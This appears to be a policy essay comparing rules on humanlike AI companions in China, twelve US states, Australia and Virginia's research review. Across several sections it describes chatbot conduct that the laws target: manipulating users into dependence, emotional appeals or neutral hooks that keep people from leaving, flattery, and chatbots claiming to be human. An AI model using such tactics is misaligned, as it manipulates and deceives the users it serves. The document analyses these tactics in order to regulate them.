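Chinese regulators restrict humanlike AI in some settings and promote it in others. Five agencies issued the Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), did not require the interaction to be ongoing. The final rules also exclude customer service, work assistants and study tools that don't involve such interaction. An AI tutor with a human name and a cheerful manner can therefore fall outside the Chinese rules while breaching New York's.

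Article 6 of China's interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services encourages companies to expand these services in child care and in companionship for elderly people, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text. CGTN (2026) reported that an official from the Cyberspace Administration acknowledged the benefits for education and elderly care but raised concerns about mental wellbeing. The government's support for these uses suggests that it does not consider humanlike AI repugnant in itself.

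Most of the rules for adults concern what a service does to its users. A chatbot may still tell adults that it loves them, but a service may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not design a service to replace social contact. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and warn users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI.

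China's rule on leaving is the most precise. When a user asks to exit, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. New York's ban on emotional appeals would cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" but perhaps not a neutral hook such as "There's one more thing you should see before you go." The Chinese rule seems to cover both. In the farewell experiments, the hook kept people talking longest and did not put them off, so lawmakers who relied on public aversion would miss it.

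The Chinese rules bar companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or virtual relative, and require a parent's consent for other humanlike services to children under 14. The Huanqiu commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* defends the ban by arguing that virtual partners waste study time, weaken social skills and leave teenagers unprepared for emotional setbacks, and that some apps conceal sexual content. Researchers could test these claims about harm. But even if they found no harm, the ban would still cover a virtual grandmother who helped a child practise reading.

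The measures also serve purposes unrelated to companionship. They ban content that incites people to subvert the state or contradicts "socialist core values," and they require companies to respect social morality. A regulator could use the morality requirement to restrict what disgusts the public, as Devlin thought the law sometimes should.

董 and 汪 (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures define key concepts poorly, don't make clear which companies are responsible, and use a single criterion, age, to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider a user's mental state. At present a severely depressed 30-year-old doesn't get the special protection given to a 17-year-old with plenty of friends, though the 30-year-old may be in more danger. But companies would then have to find out which users are depressed, which is more intrusive than finding out their age.

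Fines are low. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, only slightly more than the $25,000 New York can seek for a single violation. Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would worry a large company much more.

### Companion laws in twelve American states

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares the two countries, argues that American law lets people decide for themselves about intimacy with AI and steps in only to prevent extremes such as suicide. That reasonably describes what most states require for adults, though no longer New York. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws in September 2026, including New York for its earlier law. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.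 Ten impose extra duties toward minors, which generally include blocking sexual content and preventing manipulation.

Washington's law goes furthest on disclosure. It requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, while several other states require this only for minors. The rule can be justified without appealing to disgust or even evidence of injury, because it is wrong to deceive people about whether they are talking to a person. It is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can ask the chatbot whether it is human. But the rule covers only express claims, so a chatbot could probably still say that it is lonely.

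Connecticut instead bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most of the other states require reasonable measures against such interactions, which is an easier standard to meet. Chatbots are unpredictable enough that a cautious company might conclude that any of them is capable of such interactions.

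JCOTS says that state legislatures were responding to public concern, and cites a survey in which 60% of Americans favoured government regulation to ensure that AI outputs do not cause harm. People can want such regulation without minding whether a chatbot sounds human. JCOTS also reports that several states focused on minors because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Their laws are therefore an imperfect guide to what worries voters.

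### Australia's duty of care

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on November 25, 2026, applies to online services in general, including games, apps and AI chatbots. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that companies must reduce the risk of foreseeable harm or face fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament that nobody foresaw the dangers in the early days of the digital world, but that they could now be "easily recognized."

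Expert warnings had come earlier. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator said that chatbots which encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations were a "clear and present danger" to children, according to The Star's *AI chatbots are ‘clear danger’ to kids, Australian watchdog says* (2025). Even a chatbot with no name, face or professed feelings could do both. Public demand also influenced Australian policy. According to the Australian Government, when the minister released the draft duty-of-care law, she said the government had set its earlier social media age limit because the community said "enough was enough."

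The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that "vaguely defined" harms and very large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Brat was also defending American companies, but his argument is serious because a company that can't tell what the law requires will probably remove too much. A detailed list such as New York's gives companies more warning, though they can design around it. Under a general duty, a regulator can act against a charming but harmful product that nobody thought to list.

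### Virginia's review of the evidence

Two chatbot bills failed in Virginia in 2026. One would have banned AI companions for minors if the companions could encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. The other would have required large companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent. Legislators then studied the research, sending both bills to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a permanent research agency with two full-time staff. Kira Allmann, the agency's chief policy analyst, explained this in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026).

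In its August 2026 report, JCOTS found cases of dependence, delusion and suicide associated with chatbots among both adults and minors, but little evidence that particular designs cause such harms across the population. It still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm, companies had not done enough voluntarily, and the state needed data that only companies hold. This argument rests on the severity of the possible harm and would be just as strong if nobody found chatbots creepy.

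JCOTS supports the argument by comparing chatbots with social media, where it thinks lawmakers waited too long for scientific proof. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because JCOTS also says that research on social media and mental health remains unsettled. If so, nobody yet knows how much harm the delay caused. The case for requiring companies to report incidents is stronger, because those reports would supply the missing evidence and be useful whether or not they showed harm.

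The research changed what JCOTS proposed to regulate. In a British survey that JCOTS cites, 78% of teenagers who used AI companions said they preferred ChatGPT, so a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover most companion use. JCOTS therefore wants rules for all chatbots, including a permanent notice that the chatbot is not human, a reminder every two hours to take a break, and a way to leave the conversation that is as easy as continuing it. It would also review any law after a year.

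JCOTS suggests a much broader rule, under which every chatbot would by default avoid humanlike features such as personal pronouns and imitated empathy. Users could create an account and choose a different setting, so the rule would be much milder than a ban. New York's bill originally restricted pronouns too, but the final text does not mention them. JCOTS associates humanlike design with five of its six categories of harm, although the experiments that tested such design directly found few harmful effects. Reviewing the evidence therefore does not guarantee a narrow rule.

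JCOTS also describes a debate over whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots say and users' right to hear it. It advises legislators to regulate design instead of content, but the two are hard to separate. The words "I'll miss you," for example, are content, but a chatbot can be designed to say them to keep someone in a conversation. A ban on chatbots expressing opinions seems more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a rule requiring them to end a conversation when the user asks.

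Other states have combined study and restriction in different ways. California now requires companies to assess their chatbots' risks to children and undergo an independent audit, Levy reports. New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys while a task force studies how they affect children's development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. A moratorium protects children if the toys are harmful, but it also removes the toys researchers would need to study in ordinary homes. Five years is also long enough to put a small toymaker out of business.

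### Where the rules depart from public opinion

The table compares the rules in New York and China with the public reactions found in earlier surveys and experiments. The percentages come from the British survey of March 2024, so they show how well the rules match the British public's objections, not what persuaded either government.

| Behaviour | Public reaction | New York, under 18 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
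| Sexually explicit material | 69% opposed | Banned | Pornographic content banned for everyone |
| Customer-service chatbots that don't say whether they are AI | 68% opposed | Exempt if limited to customer service | Exempt unless they provide ongoing emotional interaction |
| Relationships with AI | 65% opposed | Banned | Virtual partners and relatives banned for minors |
| Swearing or slang | 64% opposed | No specific rule | No specific rule, though verbal abuse is banned |
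| Expressing joy or loneliness | 61% opposed | Banned | Allowed unless it manipulates users or makes them dependent |
| Flattery | People preferred it | Banned | Banned if it causes dependence and damages relationships |
| A neutral hook when the user says goodbye | Did not put people off | Possibly allowed | Apparently banned for everyone |

Both governments departed from popular dislikes when they wrote their laws. Both restrict flattery, which people enjoy, and neither has a specific rule against slang, which most of the British respondents disliked. Both exempt ordinary customer service, although a large majority of those respondents wanted customer service chatbots to identify themselves. Of the twelve state companion laws, only Hawaii's has no exception for business or other narrow uses.

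New York's law is closest to public opinion on professed feelings and relationships. But the objection in the British survey was not limited to children, and New York and China both let adults have AI partners. Adults in New York will first have to prove their age.
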